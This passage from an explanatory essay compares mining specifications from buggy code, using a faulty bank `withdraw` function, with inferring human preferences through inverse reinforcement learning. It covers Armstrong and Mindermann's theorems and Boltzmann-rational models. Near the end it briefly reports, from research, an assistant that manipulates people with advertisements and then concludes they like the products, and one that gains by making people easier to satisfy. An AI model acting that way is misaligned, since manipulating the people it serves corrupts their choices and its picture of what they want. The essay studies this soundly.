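This approach fails when the mistake is in good code. `withdraw` is short and readable, runs whenever a customer takes out money, and may not have changed for years, so it would score very well. The most influential measure was how recently and often code had changed, so repairing the function might lower its score. The scores could matter if the bank had another function for a similar job, such as a transfer that lets customers move their whole balance, but the miner would favour whichever function scored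 higher, which might be the faulty one.

### Breaking a rule on purpose

In *Testing Mined Specifications*, Gabel and Su define a rule as real if the program must follow it to be correct. For each mined rule, their tool therefore alters the program to break the rule and runs the program's tests. If the altered program still passes, the tool discards the rule.

To test a rule that call `a` comes before call `b`, the tool delays `a` until `b` has finished and changes as little else as possible. In one program, two calls always set two attributes of a file in the same order. The tests still passed when the tool reversed them, and the rule turned out to be unnecessary. In another program, `reset` always came before `execute`, and reversing them caused a crash. Some violations caused damage without raising an error. In Lucene, a search library, saving changes to an index after closing it corrupted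 the index this way.

The tool tried to break 7,848 mined rules:

| Result | Rules | The tool's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The altered program passed its tests | 4,303 | Not needed |
| The program crashed before the tool could break the rule | 1,845 | Probably not needed |
| The tool found no way to break the rule | 963 | Unimportant |
| The program failed once the tool had broken the rule | 737 | Probably real |

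According to the tests, 55% of the rules were unnecessary. Gabel and Su examined 25 of these by hand and found no mistakes. They are less confident about the 1,845 rules in the second row, because the tool never completed those experiments. The study took two weeks of processor time.

The same kind of experiment would work on the rule that `withdraw` writes its log entry before it changes the balance, which no ordinary test run can refute. A tool can swap the two lines and, if every test still passes, discard the rule as incidental. That would be a mistake if the bank needs the log entry to survive a crash, and the tool would avoid it only if one of the tests simulated a crash between the two lines.

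To break the rule that balances stay above zero, a tool would have to let `withdraw` pay out a full balance, which is the repair that the bank needs. The tool would then need a standard for judging the altered program. By default, Gabel and Su's tool records the results of running the original, "assumed-correct" program on random inputs and counts any later difference as a failure. The original refuses to pay 300 from an account of 300, and the altered version pays it, so if the random inputs included such a case, the tool would report that the program needs the rule. A test written by somebody who knows the bank's policy would give the right verdict, but it would have exposed the bug without any experiment.

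Deliberately breaking a rule can show whether the program's present behaviour depends on it, which separates incidental rules from the rest. But that behaviour depends on both wanted rules and rules that encode a defect, so the test can't distinguish between those two.

### Learning from repairs

A repair shows which of two versions of the code a developer preferred, information that neither version contains by itself. A miner that learns from repairs relies on the assumption that developers usually improve code when they change it deliberately.

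Paletov, Tsankov and colleagues (2018) applied this to cryptography in *Inferring Crypto API Rules from Code Changes*. They collected thousands of changes to programs that use Java's cryptographic operations, and filtered out changes that didn't affect how those operations were used, such as changes to code layout. They then grouped similar changes and derived 13 security rules from the groups.

The direction of developers' changes could reveal a defect where a majority vote fails, as it does for the insecure ECB encryption mode. If 50 developers replace ECB with another mode and only one does the reverse, ECB is probably the mistake, even if most apps still use it.

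Repairs can be incomplete, though. The encryption in the password manager from Egele and colleagues' study was still weak after its developer replaced ECB. A miner that treated the new version as correct might learn the remaining mistake along with the improvement. And if nobody has noticed a mistake, as with `withdraw`, there is no repair to learn from.

If several other banks had repaired similar functions by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to", a tool could flag the comparison in `withdraw` as a possible defect. But a bank that introduces a minimum balance of 1 makes the opposite change, and the code alone doesn't show whether a change corrects a mistake or follows a new policy. The developer's note explaining the change might show which it is.

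### Turning descriptions into checks

Most functions have an informative name, and many have a comment or some documentation. A tool that writes rules from these descriptions without looking at the code relies on them being correct and complete enough to check the code against.

Older tools could do this only for comments in a fairly regular form, but language models can work from ordinary prose. In the 2024 study nl2postcond, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues had models write postconditions from natural-language descriptions. According to Lahiri, a co-author, the postconditions caught one in eight bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. Daikon had missed some of these bugs.

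Postconditions alone can cause false alarms, because a verifier may try inputs that nobody meant the function to handle. In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) therefore asked models to write complete contracts, which also include preconditions. The models saw each function's name, parameters and description, but not its body.

One of the functions converts the time on a 24-hour clock into the angles of the clock hands. Its programmer forgot to handle times after the first 12 hours. GPT-5 wrote a contract that allowed only valid times, and a verifier then found that the function broke the contract at 12:00:00. When GPT-5 wrote only a postcondition, the verifier reported a failure at an invalid time of -1 hours, -1 minutes and -1 seconds.

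Let f(x) be what the program does with input x, and g(x) what it should do. A contract with precondition Pre and postcondition Post is *sound* if, for every x that satisfies Pre, x is a valid input and Post(x, g(x)) is true. Suppose a verifier finds an x for which Pre(x) is true but Post(x, f(x)) is false. If the contract is sound, f(x) and g(x) must be different, so the program has a bug. Researchers can check soundness in an experiment because they have a reference program to serve as g. In practice nobody has such a program, so the description has to take its place.

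On 164 programming exercises, 81% of GPT-5's contracts passed the soundness check, compared with 13% of its postconditions alone. Richter and Wehrheim also collected 31 real bugs from solutions to introductory programming tasks. The verifier found 14 of these bugs with contracts from each of three models, but only three to five with postconditions alone. Some of the missed bugs were due to the verifier itself, which could confirm only 19 of the 31 even with handwritten contracts.

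If the description of `withdraw` is that customers can take out any amount up to and including their balance, a model might write this:

```
def check_withdraw(balance, amount):
    if not (0 < amount <= balance):        # precondition
        return
    result = withdraw(balance, amount)
    assert result == balance - amount      # postcondition
```

A verifier would expose the bug by finding that `withdraw` refuses 300 from an account of 300, although the precondition allows it. If the only description is "up to their balance", the model has to interpret that phrase, and if it has only the function's name, it has to rely on what other banks do.

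A conflict between description and code doesn't show which is wrong. One function in the same collection approximates square roots to within a margin the user chooses. The models concluded from its description that the error must be *less than* the margin, but the code only ensures that the error is *less than or equal to* it. For the square root of 2 with a margin of 0.25, the code returns 1.5, whose square is 2.25, so the error is exactly 0.25. This code was the reference version, which was supposed to be correct. Richter and Wehrheim reported the conflict to the collection's maintainers, who could correct either the description or the code.

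### What happens when the model also sees the code

Several recent methods use descriptions but still depend on the code. *SPECMIND* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives a model both and lets it revise a postcondition over several rounds. The model gets feedback on whether the postcondition holds in the tests and whether it rejects deliberately altered versions of the program. On the same 164 exercises, the share of postconditions that held in all the tests rose from 73% to 99%, and the share of altered programs that the postconditions rejected rose from 36% to 90%.

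These scores measure agreement with a program that the researchers assume is correct. Le and colleagues also tested the postconditions on 384 real faulty programs and rejected up to 39.6% of them. But the model had written those postconditions from the corrected versions. A postcondition written from the faulty `withdraw` could get credit for rejecting the repaired version, as a rule can in SpecFuzzer's ranking.

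In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) hid the code from the models completely. For each of ten bugs from Defects4J, they compared the faulty and corrected versions and wrote the intended change as a requirement in ordinary language. Five models then wrote oracles from the requirements. Four of the five matched the researchers' reading of the requirement more often than they matched the program, but the differences were small. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, matched the requirement in 88.9% of cases and the program in 85.9%. These requirements were also better than most projects could supply, because the researchers could see each bug and its repair when they wrote them.

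Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured separately how often tests *trigger* a fault, by supplying an input that causes faulty output, and how often they *detect* it, by also expecting a different output. They used 6,066 faults from programs written by language models, each triggered by fewer than a quarter of the available tests. Test suites written by a model triggered roughly a third of these faults on average but detected only 1% to 2%.

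The researchers then kept the test inputs that triggered faults and had a model write new expected outputs from the task description, without seeing the code. In the best case, the detection rate rose from 1% to 28.6%, but the average improvement was only about 6.6%.

Even with perfect expected outputs, the average suite would have missed about two thirds of these faults, because none of its inputs triggered them. The rest of the shortfall must come from models misreading the descriptions or from descriptions that leave cases unspecified. Stronger models might misread fewer descriptions, but they can't determine how full withdrawals should be handled from a description that leaves this out.

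### Asking people to judge the rules

Another option is to show the mined rules to people and let them remove the wrong ones. Staats, Hong and colleagues, in *Understanding User Understanding*, tested how well people do this. Thirty students at two South Korean universities each studied one of three Java classes and then judged between 84 and 127 of the rules that Daikon had inferred for it. This table gives the average share that they misjudged:

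| Java class | Correct rules: graduate students | Correct rules: undergraduates | Incorrect rules: graduate students | Incorrect rules: undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 9.1% | 25.5% | 44.5% | 58.6% |
| Matrix | 24.1% | 31.0% | 26.1% | 39.9% |
| Polynomial | 28.6% | 31.7% | 53.9% | 45.3% |

The students did better on correct rules but still rejected many of them. Staats and colleagues expected people to do worse on more complex programs but found no clear evidence that they did. Grades and experience didn't predict the results either.

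In this study, a rule was "incorrect" if it was false of the code. The researchers found such rules by searching for runs that broke them, with random tests and by hand. They told the students to assume that the program was right, because they presented the rules as a way to check later versions against the current one. They also removed all preconditions, since a precondition expresses the programmer's intention, which a tester can't know. So the students had all the information they needed in the printout. If they had judged the faulty `withdraw`, the right answer for "balances stay above zero" would have been "correct".

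Someone who knows the bank's policy might find it easier to judge whether a rule matches the intention than someone who has only the code. They could reject the rule about balances without reading any code, because they know that customers may empty their accounts.

An earlier study by Nimmer and Ernst was more encouraging. Its 33 participants, mostly graduate students at two American universities, used Daikon's rules to help prove small programs correct. Daikon made them more likely to succeed on two of the three programs, and its incorrect rules were usually easy to remove.

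The choice of programs can't fully explain the contrast, because both studies used the same stack class, and the undergraduates in South Korea misjudged more of the incorrect rules for that class than for any other. A more likely explanation is that Nimmer and Ernst's participants used the static checker ESC/Java, which flagged the rules it couldn't prove, while Staats and colleagues' participants worked on paper without such a tool. The studies also used different measures, since Nimmer and Ernst recorded whether participants completed a proof and Staats and colleagues scored every judgement.

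A checker makes the task easier by comparing the rules with the code. But because it relies on the code, a user who followed its advice about `withdraw` would keep the wrong rule and delete the right one.

### Asking about a single withdrawal

People may do better with concrete cases than with general rules. Lahiri gives the example of a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The flaw is easy to see with the inputs [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], because the specification accepts an empty result even though the lists share 2 and 3.

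TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped to develop, asks users about cases like this one. The user describes a program, and a language model writes several versions of it. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the versions disagree and turns them into questions. For the common elements of two lists, it might show the user this test:

```
common([1, 2, 2], [2, 2, 3]) == [2, 2]
```

The user answers yes, no or undefined. Here, "no" means the result shouldn't contain repeats, so TiCoder discards the versions that keep them. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, up from 40% without it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, so the gain may differ in ordinary work.

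This method assumes that users know what they want in a particular case, even if they have never stated a general rule. It suits `withdraw` very well. Versions with "less than" and "less than or equal to" differ only when a customer asks for the full balance, so any question that separates them has to be about such a withdrawal. Someone at the bank could answer it without seeing any code:

```
withdraw(300, 300) == 0
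```

A single "yes" answer is enough to expose the bug. For the small bank with nine possible calls, nine yes-or-no questions would identify the right policy among the 512 possible ones, because each answer rules out half of those left. A real bank has far too many possible withdrawals to ask about each one, so the tool has to choose its questions well.

TiCoder chooses which inputs to ask about by looking for disagreement between versions of a program, and this fails if all the versions contain the same mistake. Programs written separately often share mistakes, especially at boundaries. If every version rejects a withdrawal of the full balance, TiCoder finds no disagreement that would lead it to ask about that case. A tool that starts from existing code could avoid this by changing each comparison sign in turn and asking about an input for which the change alters the result. It would then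 ask about the full balance even if no model had flagged a bug.

The answer also depends on who gives it. A developer who has just read `amount < balance` may say "no" because that is what the code does. The bank would do better to ask someone who knows its policy and has not yet seen the code.

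## Is inferring a person's goals from demonstrations the same problem?

People also make mistakes, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want. The method of inferring goals from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores how good each outcome or action is, and a learner works out how to earn as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of somebody performing a task.

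Steinhardt and Evans, two AI researchers, give the example of learning from an expert driver. The states sᵢ are the car's successive positions, and the actions aᵢ are what the driver does with the steering wheel and brake. A learner can then rank each possible reward function R by

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

P(R) is how plausible the reward function was before the learner saw any driving. It is multiplied by the probability that somebody with that reward function would have driven this way. Calculating this second probability requires a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how an agent's goals turn into actions, including its mistakes. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator acts optimally, apart from random lapses.

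### Why perfect prediction isn't enough

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sets aside the practical difficulties by supposing that the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only has to find a reasonable representation of roughly what that person wants. He considers even this "easy" problem wide open.

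A learner with a complete table of the person's behaviour can imitate them perfectly, mistakes included, which is enough to match an expert. To do better, the learner needs a model of the person's mistakes, so that it can depart from the table where the person was wrong and follow it everywhere else. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Engineers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but that can't help here because the table already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly.

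He accepts that simple error models work for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. He thinks describing all the ways people fall short of their goals may be no easier than describing everything people do.

### One dessert, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into theorems. In this field, a *policy* is a complete rule for what an agent does in each situation, and has nothing to do with a bank's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's policy π as the result of applying a *planner* p to a reward function R:

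π = p(R)

The planner p is a behaviour model stated exactly, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blunders. The learner observes the policy π and has to work out both p and the reward function R. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the policy if together they produce it.

Suppose that a canteen offers cake or fruit for dessert, and Ruth takes cake every day. At least four pairs are compatible with this:

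| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Ruth takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes whatever has the higher reward | 1 | 0 | cake |
| Anti-rational: takes whatever has the lower reward | −1 | 0 | cake |
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | cake |
| Weak-willed: takes whatever is sweeter | 0 | 1 | cake |

Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct a rational, an anti-rational and an indifferent pair for any policy. Ruth's friends might give an explanation like the weak-willed pair. A computer assistant meant to serve Ruth's goals should order her cake if the rational pair is right, fruit if the anti-rational or the weak-willed pair is right, and either dessert if the indifferent pair is right.

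Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs the observed policy.

They also consider how badly the assistant could do. The *regret* of a policy is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward this one earns. Rewards in their set-up lie between −1 and 1, so if the assistant always orders cake, and Ruth's rewards are −1 for cake and 1 for fruit, the regret is 2 for each dessert, which is the maximum. If the assistant tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, whatever Ruth wants. An earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that no policy can guarantee a regret below half the maximum. Without an assumption about Ruth's planner, then, even an assistant that knew everything she would ever do would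 have no better guarantee than a coin toss.

### More lunches don't help

Researchers already knew that inverse reinforcement learning had ambiguities, but those were less harmful. Doubling all rewards doesn't change which action is best, so behaviour can't reveal their scale, and nobody needs to know it. Other ambiguities disappear with more varied observations. If Ruth is rational and takes cake when both desserts are free, a learner can find out how much more she values it by raising its price until she switches.

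That experiment works only on the assumption that Ruth is rational. The anti-rational planner with the negated rewards makes the same choice as the rational planner in every canteen and at every price, because the option with the highest reward also has the lowest negated reward. The indifferent planner also makes the same choices, since it is defined by her complete policy. New observations can refute the weak-willed pair, for example if Ruth refuses a dessert sweeter than cake, but they refute only its planner. The learner can still assign fruit a reward of 1 by adopting a different account of her weakness.

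Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the whole policy, so further observation adds no information. This makes their result different from the impossibility argument by Ammons and colleagues about generalising from error-free examples, which depends on the miner never seeing all of them. It is closer to the example of the nine withdrawals, where the table was complete but still excluded none of the 512 possible rules for the bank.

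### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

Scientists routinely face many theories that fit the same data, and prefer the simple ones. The paper's main result is that this preference doesn't eliminate the anti-rational Ruth, even though she looks contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Anyone who has a compatible pair can obtain the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes only a few more instructions. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy:

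K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

In the other direction, a few instructions amounting to "do what Ruth does, and value nothing" turn the policy into an indifferent pair. The rational pair is just as easy to construct, with a reward of 1 for whatever Ruth would do and 0 for everything else. Reversing the signs gives the anti-rational pair. All three are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

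Armstrong and Mindermann say that a pair her friends would find reasonable is probably more complex, because it has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this *anchoring bias* would have to explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The rational pair needs no such details, since it contains no mistakes.

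Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reasonable pair of planner and rewards from the same pair with both reversed. Suppose the weak-willed account of Ruth is true. Reversing both her rewards and how her planner responds to them gives a pair that predicts the same lunches and is about as complex, but leads to the opposite recommendation about dessert.

These arguments depend on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann admit. Somebody could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for Ruth's true planner and reward function, and every other pair takes millions of characters. They restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign take few instructions, and concede that defining "reasonable" is an open problem. This seems less damaging than it sounds, because to choose a language that favours the true pair, we would already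 have to know the pair, or at least know a good deal about people.

Small differences in program length do matter more than the phrase "about as complex" suggests. In the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's initial probability, so a ten-bit difference favours one pair over another by a factor of about 1,000. But whether those bits count against Ruth's true rewards or against their negative may depend on trivial features of the programming language, since a program that searches for the smallest number is no longer than one that searches for the largest.

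The claim that reasonable pairs are more complex is the weakest part of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it informally. An explanation can be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. If Ruth's brain combines something like goals with something like planning, the shortest program for her policy might do so too. The indifferent pair would have to include that program to reproduce her choices, which would make it slightly longer than the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann's best evidence against this is that philosophers, economists and psychologists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to goals and haven't found one. That is suggestive, but many true theories took a long time to find. The problem of the negated pair remains even if the conjecture is false.

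All compatible pairs of planner and reward function predict the same lunches for Ruth, so a learner that only has to predict her lunches can use any of them. The choice of pair matters when an assistant keeps the reward function and replaces her planner with a better one.

### Looking inside the player

Two people can behave identically for different reasons, and the difference might be visible in how they reach their decisions. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing with great confidence. Alice decides to call, which means matching his bet and comparing cards. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. This is a Python version of their two accounts:

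```
def play_for_money(cards, board, bob):
    chance = estimate_from_cards(cards, board)
    return "call" if chance > 0.5 else "fold"

def play_for_love(cards, board, bob):
    chance = estimate_from_behaviour(bob)
    return "call" if chance < 0.5 else "fold"
```

In this hand, both functions return "call", but anyone who can read the code can tell the functions apart. The player who wants money calls because she sees that her cards will probably win, while the player who wants to please Bob calls because she infers from his confidence that she will probably lose.

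However, this reading assumes that names such as `chance` and `estimate_from_cards` mean what they seem to mean. Programmers choose names to communicate, but the parts of Alice's brain have no such labels.

Armstrong gives another example, this time without labels. An agent repeatedly presses one of two buttons, and whenever an outsider presses a third button, X, the agent switches to the other. This is the agent's complete algorithm. Pressing X could be coercive brain surgery that overrides what the agent wants, a release from an annoying social obligation, or a change in which button gives the agent pleasure. Whether pressing X harms the agent depends on the interpretation, but the algorithm is the same under all three.

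### What normative assumptions add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that it can't deduce from observation. Two examples are "People do better than chance at getting what they want" and "If Ruth says she regrets the cake, she probably preferred the fruit."

*Normative assumptions*, a later post, shows how much everyday judgement depends on these assumptions. Suppose a shopper pays more for something after seeing a high random number. Most people would call this a bias. If she instead pays more because the seller complimented her rather than insulting her, that seems partly reasonable. If the whole exchange is also on public broadcast, paying more for a compliment looks perfectly rational. In each case an apparently irrelevant event raises the price she will pay. We judge the cases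 differently because we already believe that public humiliation, unlike a random number, is relevant to what people value.

People infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests that we may be born with some of them. One commenter there proposes that we understand others by simulating them with a similar brain, and notes that we find it harder to infer the goals of people whose minds work very differently from ours.

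### Does anyone need to worry about an anti-rational Ruth?

The theorem may seem to be of little practical interest, because no sensible engineer would accept the anti-rational explanation. A commenter on Armstrong's button example argued this by pointing out that he had picked up a knife that morning and used it to make a sandwich, not to stab himself. If we assume that people usually avoid disasters when they easily can, we can rule out the anti-rational explanation and many others. A few more assumptions of this kind might leave mostly harmless explanations.

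Armstrong replied that it is easy to reject any particular bad explanation, but that a vast number remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Armstrong argued that adding enough examples to eliminate them all would more or less amount to writing out the right reward function by hand. The commenter thought this too pessimistic, since the assumptions needn't single out one reward function if the remaining ones are good enough. Neither of them showed that they were right. The commenter sketched a scoring rule that a learner could use, and Armstrong expected its problems to become clear once somebody specified it fully.

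Both accept that something must be added, but they disagree about how much. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes two possibilities. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and the learner can then make sense of everything else humans have written about the subject, including the psychology literature. In the pessimistic one, the categories are too entangled for a few labels to separate. The anchoring bias, for instance, is formally very similar to a matter of taste. The learner would then agree with us on the labelled examples but be badly wrong elsewhere, and making it more intelligent wouldn't help.

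Language models can now explain the anchoring bias and recognise textbook cases of it, which supports the optimistic view of ordinary cases. It is less clear what the models should do when people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people who heard an argument changed their minds about which of two choices was rational.

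Engineers may also add normative assumptions without noticing. In a talk, Armstrong imagined a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article it obviously should have kept. The programmer treats this as a bug and patches it. But the judgment that the filter should have kept the article reflects the programmer's own values, and the patch adds those values to the system. This often works, because people's values tend to be similar.

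### When the model of the person is wrong

Even if a learner avoids the extreme explanations, it can go wrong with a behaviour model that looks sensible, such as the common assumption that people lapse at random. Suppose a learner considers only two possibilities: that Ruth's reward is 1 for cake and 0 for fruit, or the reverse. It assumes she chooses each dessert with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Each time she takes cake, the odds that she prefers cake rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. After ten lunches with cake, they have risen by a factor of about 22,000. If Ruth in fact has a weakness for sweet things and wishes she ate fruit, the learner grows more certain of the wrong answer every day, much as Daikon grows more confident in the rule about positive balances with every withdrawal.

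Steinhardt and Evans tried this on a case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One model treated her as rational apart from random lapses. After she had relaxed for six days, it gave a very high probability that finishing the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, the estimate returned roughly to where it had started, because the model could only account for the whole sequence by treating her choices as very random. A second model allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to immediate costs, and it never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

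The model can also be wrong about what a person knows or can do. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours may infer that she likes walking. It may also infer that someone who keeps forgetting his passwords enjoys resetting them. And if it wrongly assumes that a person could have taken some action, it may infer that she had a strong reason not to.

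Long-term plans create a different problem. Suppose a student spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on the 100th. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that represents her plan could reach 100%, but a few small errors in it would push it below 99%, and a learner that selects models by accuracy would then choose the wrong one. That learner would also fail if conditions changed, because it would predict that she would continue the boring work even after somebody offered her a short cut to the goal.

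More varied observations would correct that mistake, but may not be enough for Bob, a long-term smoker. Bob would go on smoking even if a completely effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks, so the theory that he values smoking predicts what he would do in a wide range of circumstances. Steinhardt and Evans still think an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments. They base this on what people know about addiction, which they doubt formal assumptions can easily capture. They mention the idea of giving more weight to the choices people make after careful reflection, which is itself a normative assumption, though a plausible one.

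### The same puzzle in `withdraw`

A program is also the product of something that somebody wanted and a fallible process that turned it into behaviour. In place of a reward function there are the wishes of the bank, and in place of a planner there is everything that happened between those wishes and the finished code. All the explanations of Ruth's lunches have counterparts for `withdraw`:

| What the bank wants | How this became the code | Counterpart for Ruth |
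|---|---|---|
| At least 1 must stay in every account | The programmer implemented it perfectly | Rational, prefers cake |
| Customers may take everything | The programmer typed one wrong comparison sign | Weak-willed, prefers fruit |
| Pay what the code refuses, and refuse what it pays | The programmer did the reverse of what the bank asked | Anti-rational, prefers fruit |
| Anything at all | A supplier sells every bank the same code | Indifferent |

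The code could be a correct implementation of "refuse to empty the account" or a faulty implementation of "allow it", just as Ruth could take cake because she wants it or by mistake. Running the function can't show which is true. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because that tends to favour the one without mistakes.

We dismiss the perverse programmer because we make the normative assumption that programmers try to do what their employers ask. Methods for separating defects from intentions rest on assumptions of the same type. For example, miners that follow the majority assume that programmers are usually right, and miners that learn from repairs assume that programmers' changes are usually improvements. Neither assumption follows from the behaviour of the program being studied.

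The supplier who sells everyone the same code is less far-fetched than an indifferent Ruth. Something similar happened with AdMob, which chose a constant encryption key that ended up in thousands of apps. In such cases, the code is very weak evidence of what any particular customer wanted.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The logic is the same in both cases, but software engineers can often check their assumptions against a written standard. We know that the majority was right about X11 because researchers could consult a manual, and that it was wrong about ECB mode because they could consult established rules of cryptography. A researcher who assumes that Ruth's mistakes are rare has no comparable standard to check that assumption against.

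We can also compare a program with others that are supposed to do the same thing. If one closes its files and another doesn't, at least one of them is probably wrong or wasteful. But if Ruth takes cake and her colleague takes fruit, both may be getting exactly what they want, so pooling many people's behaviour doesn't isolate mistakes as pooling programs can. Even when people do share a goal, their errors may coincide, because biases such as anchoring affect most people in the same direction. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment also shared some mistakes, but with human biases this is the norm.

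An engineer can run `withdraw` a thousand times on the same input, or change one comparison sign and run it again. Nobody can repeat Ruth's lunch under the same conditions, because she remembers yesterday's cake, and nobody can change just one of her biases and have her choose again. Christiano's complete table of behaviour is therefore nearly achievable for a short function but purely hypothetical for a person. The bug in `withdraw` also has a definite place in the text, and correcting it leaves the rest of the function unchanged. Ruth's fondness for sugar can't be isolated in this way, because it may be a weakness when she buys lunch and a good reason for her choice at a birthday party.

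An assistant can influence the person it is learning from, whereas observing a program doesn't change what its owner wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and concludes that they really like the products. They also show that an assistant uncertain about a person's reward function may gain by making the person easier to satisfy.

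We could also ask people what they want. One "yes" from somebody at the bank was enough to expose the bug in `withdraw`. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the difficulty of identifying rewards from demonstrations as one reason to ask people for feedback instead. But Ruth's answers are also behaviour, and they come from the same fallible mind that chooses her desserts. She may say that she would rather eat fruit because it is true, or because it sounds better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) points out that learning from stated preferences also requires a model of how people arrive at them, and that a poor model can lead to a poor reward function. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* proposes assuming that what people say and what they do should mostly agree, with rules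 for the cases where they don't, but somebody still has to choose those rules.

The bank's staff are fallible too, and may misstate what the bank wants, but the bank has a procedure for settling the matter. If its managers have never considered full withdrawals, they can meet, pick a rule and announce it, and from then on that rule is the standard for the code. A person's goals may not be written down anywhere, and may not be settled at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture much of what people value. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that researchers who collect data on choices often make people choose between options that they can't compare. Ruth may value both pleasure and health without a fixed view of how to trade one off against the other. She still has to choose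 a dessert, and a learner that assumes she has a single reward function will find one that fits her choice.

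## How far can a learner get by modelling the demonstrator's mistakes?

The learner that grew surer every day that Ruth wanted cake was using the standard behaviour model of inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Its general form is

P(a) ∝ exp(β × V(a))

P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and V(a) is how much that action is worth to them, including any reward they could still get afterwards. The number β describes how reliably they choose well. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if β is large, they almost always take the best action. Researchers call this model *Boltzmann rationality*, after a formula of the same form in physics.

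### A habit that looks like a preference

For Ruth's two desserts, the formula gives

V(cake) − V(fruit) = (1/β) × ln(P(cake) / P(fruit))

Suppose that Ruth prefers fruit but takes cake on 80% of days out of habit. She is then four times as likely to take cake, so the learner infers that cake is worth more to her by ln 4 / β, or about 1.39 if β is 1. This table shows what happens to the estimate as the learner sees more lunches:

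| Lunches | Estimated advantage of cake | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.39 | −0.16 to 2.94 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 0.90 to 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 1.39 | 1.23 to 1.54 |
| 10,000 | 1.39 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

After ten lunches, the learner can't quite rule out that Ruth prefers fruit. After 100, it wrongly concludes that she wants cake, because even if she were indifferent, the chance of her choosing cake 80 or more times would be less than one in a billion. As the AI researcher Rohin Shah explained in an interview with Daniel Filan, to keep believing in the person's real preference, the learner would have to think that the person tosses a coin in every such situation and that it keeps landing on the bad action.

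Now suppose that Ruth means to take fruit every day but takes cake on 20% of days because she isn't paying attention. The same formula gives fruit an advantage of ln 4 / β, which ranks the desserts correctly but may get the size of the advantage wrong. If her attention lapses one day in five whatever is at stake, the learner will infer the same advantage (1.39 when β = 1) whether she slightly prefers fruit or needs to avoid an allergic reaction to the cake.

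*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives an exact condition that separates these two cases. With unlimited data, a learner that uses the exponential model identifies the best behaviour if and only if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other. If Ruth had five desserts to choose from and took her favourite on only 30% of days, the learner would still identify it, as long as she took each of the others less often.

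Identifying the best behaviour may not be enough, because the canteen may run out of fruit. The learner then needs the right order for the other desserts, and it will get that order wrong if Ruth takes her least favourite from habit more often than her second favourite. Skalse and Abate prove that the exponential model is guaranteed to rank everything correctly only if the person follows it. The value of β doesn't matter, since doubling it halves the inferred differences in value between desserts without changing their order. A learner that assumes Ruth never makes mistakes does much worse. If she took cake by mistake even once, it would conclude that cake is at least as good as fruit. Skalse and Abate find that any departure from this assumption can lead the learner to wrong conclusions.

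### Do small errors stay small?

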